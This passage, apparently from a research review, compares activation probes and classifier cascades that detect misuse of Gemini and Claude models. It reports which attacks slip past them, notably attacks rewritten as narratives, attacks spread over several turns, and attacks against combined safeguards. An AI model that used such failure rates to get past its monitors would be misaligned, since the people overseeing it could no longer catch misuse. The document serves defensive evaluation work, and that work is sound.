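$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

The score $v_j$ measures the evidence of an attack at token $j$, and the weight $\alpha_j$ is larger for tokens the probe has learned to treat as important. The prompt's score is its highest $\bar v_t$. The full probe has ten sets of weights and scores.

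The researchers trained the probe on short prompts and conversations, because training on long ones made a comparable probe 22 times as expensive to train. They then tested it on harmless prompts and attacks that differed from the training data in several ways. For comparison, the table includes the simple averaging probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to classify the prompt:

| Test | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
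|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 8.20% | 19.67% |
| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Plain attacks missed | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
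| Attacks in known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

The selected probe does much better than simple averaging, particularly on long prompts and known jailbreaks. It also has a much lower false-positive rate on ordinary coding prompts than the detectors Tehabsim and colleagues tested, although the prompts and the kind of misuse are different. In the service with 100,000 prompts, a 0.7% rate would still mean about 700 false alarms.

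The last two rows are especially relevant to framing. Although the training data included no jailbreaks, the selected probe missed fewer attacks when known jailbreak text was added than when the same attacks were presented plainly. The added text apparently made many attacks easier to catch, perhaps because the probe scored some of that text as malicious, or because longer prompts gave it more chances to produce a high score.

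For the narratives, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote prompts that made the attack a natural part of a story, and another model checked that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed more than 40% of these prompts, possibly because a fluent story contains fewer of the words that usually accompany a cyberattack. The narrative could also change how the model represents the request, but the test doesn't measure this.

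Other versions of the probe caught more of the narratives but flagged many harmless prompts. One missed only 3.94% of the narratives, but it flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security. The researchers chose their thresholds to avoid such false alarms, giving each one on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. None of the sets of harmless prompts consists of fiction or role-play, so the results don't show how often the selected probe would flag a novelist writing about a hacker.

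Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the probe would let through a prompt scoring 0.05, flag one scoring 0.95 as an attack, and send one scoring 0.5 to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either classifier alone. They also report a cascade that did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the savings are more certain than the gain in accuracy.

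Google drew on these findings for the probes it has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini. But the published error rates were measured on the researchers' test sets and may not match those in everyday use.

### Combining probes with separate classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar approach for Anthropic's Claude models. Its linear probes classify whole exchanges, including the model's answer, whereas the Gemini probes classify only the user's input. Including the answer could help with attacks like the hidden-word example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the harmful topic only after it had started to answer. Kramár and colleagues report that the Claude probes use activations from every layer.

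The probes are trained on labels from a larger classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. These labels are "soft", so an ambiguous exchange might be labelled 0.6 instead of harmful or harmless. The probes therefore learn to match the larger classifier's scores using much less computation, but they could also learn some of its mistakes.

The researchers set every system they compared to refuse 0.1% of exchanges from WildChat, a tenth of the strictest target that Tehabsim and colleagues used. They then tested the systems on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best linear probe was almost as robust as the smaller separate classifiers, one of which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining probes with separate classifiers made the system more robust and cheaper to run.

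Both companies' probes are trained to predict whether a request or exchange is harmful, not to detect a named framing feature such as "role-play" or "hypothetical". Training determines which activations a probe uses, so it may or may not rely on the model's response to a fictional setting. The probes' success is therefore evidence that activations can help detect misuse, but not that the framing components described by Pan and colleagues would make good detectors.

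The benefit of combining two safeguards depends on whether they miss the same attacks, which Alotaibi and Ahmed express as a formula. If the safeguards miss shares $a$ and $b$ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is $c$, the share that gets past both is

$$ab + c\,\sqrt{(a-a^2)(b-b^2)}$$

If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks, only 4% of attacks get past both when their misses are independent, but 12% do when the misses have a correlation of 0.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do, which would explain why combining a probe with a classifier works well.

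Alotaibi and Ahmed are less optimistic about combining safeguards in general. They attacked seven safeguards separately, including their two probes, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through each one. Two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from this. The formula assumes that both safeguards receive the same prompt, but here each faced its own version of the attack, so the results don't contradict those for Claude. They do show that two safeguards can look very different and still fail on the same requests.

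Most of the protection in their experiment came from one safeguard, a separate language model trained to classify harmful text. It reduced the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, though a second kind of attack still succeeded in 19% of attempts. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% the researchers would have expected from the safeguards' individual results.
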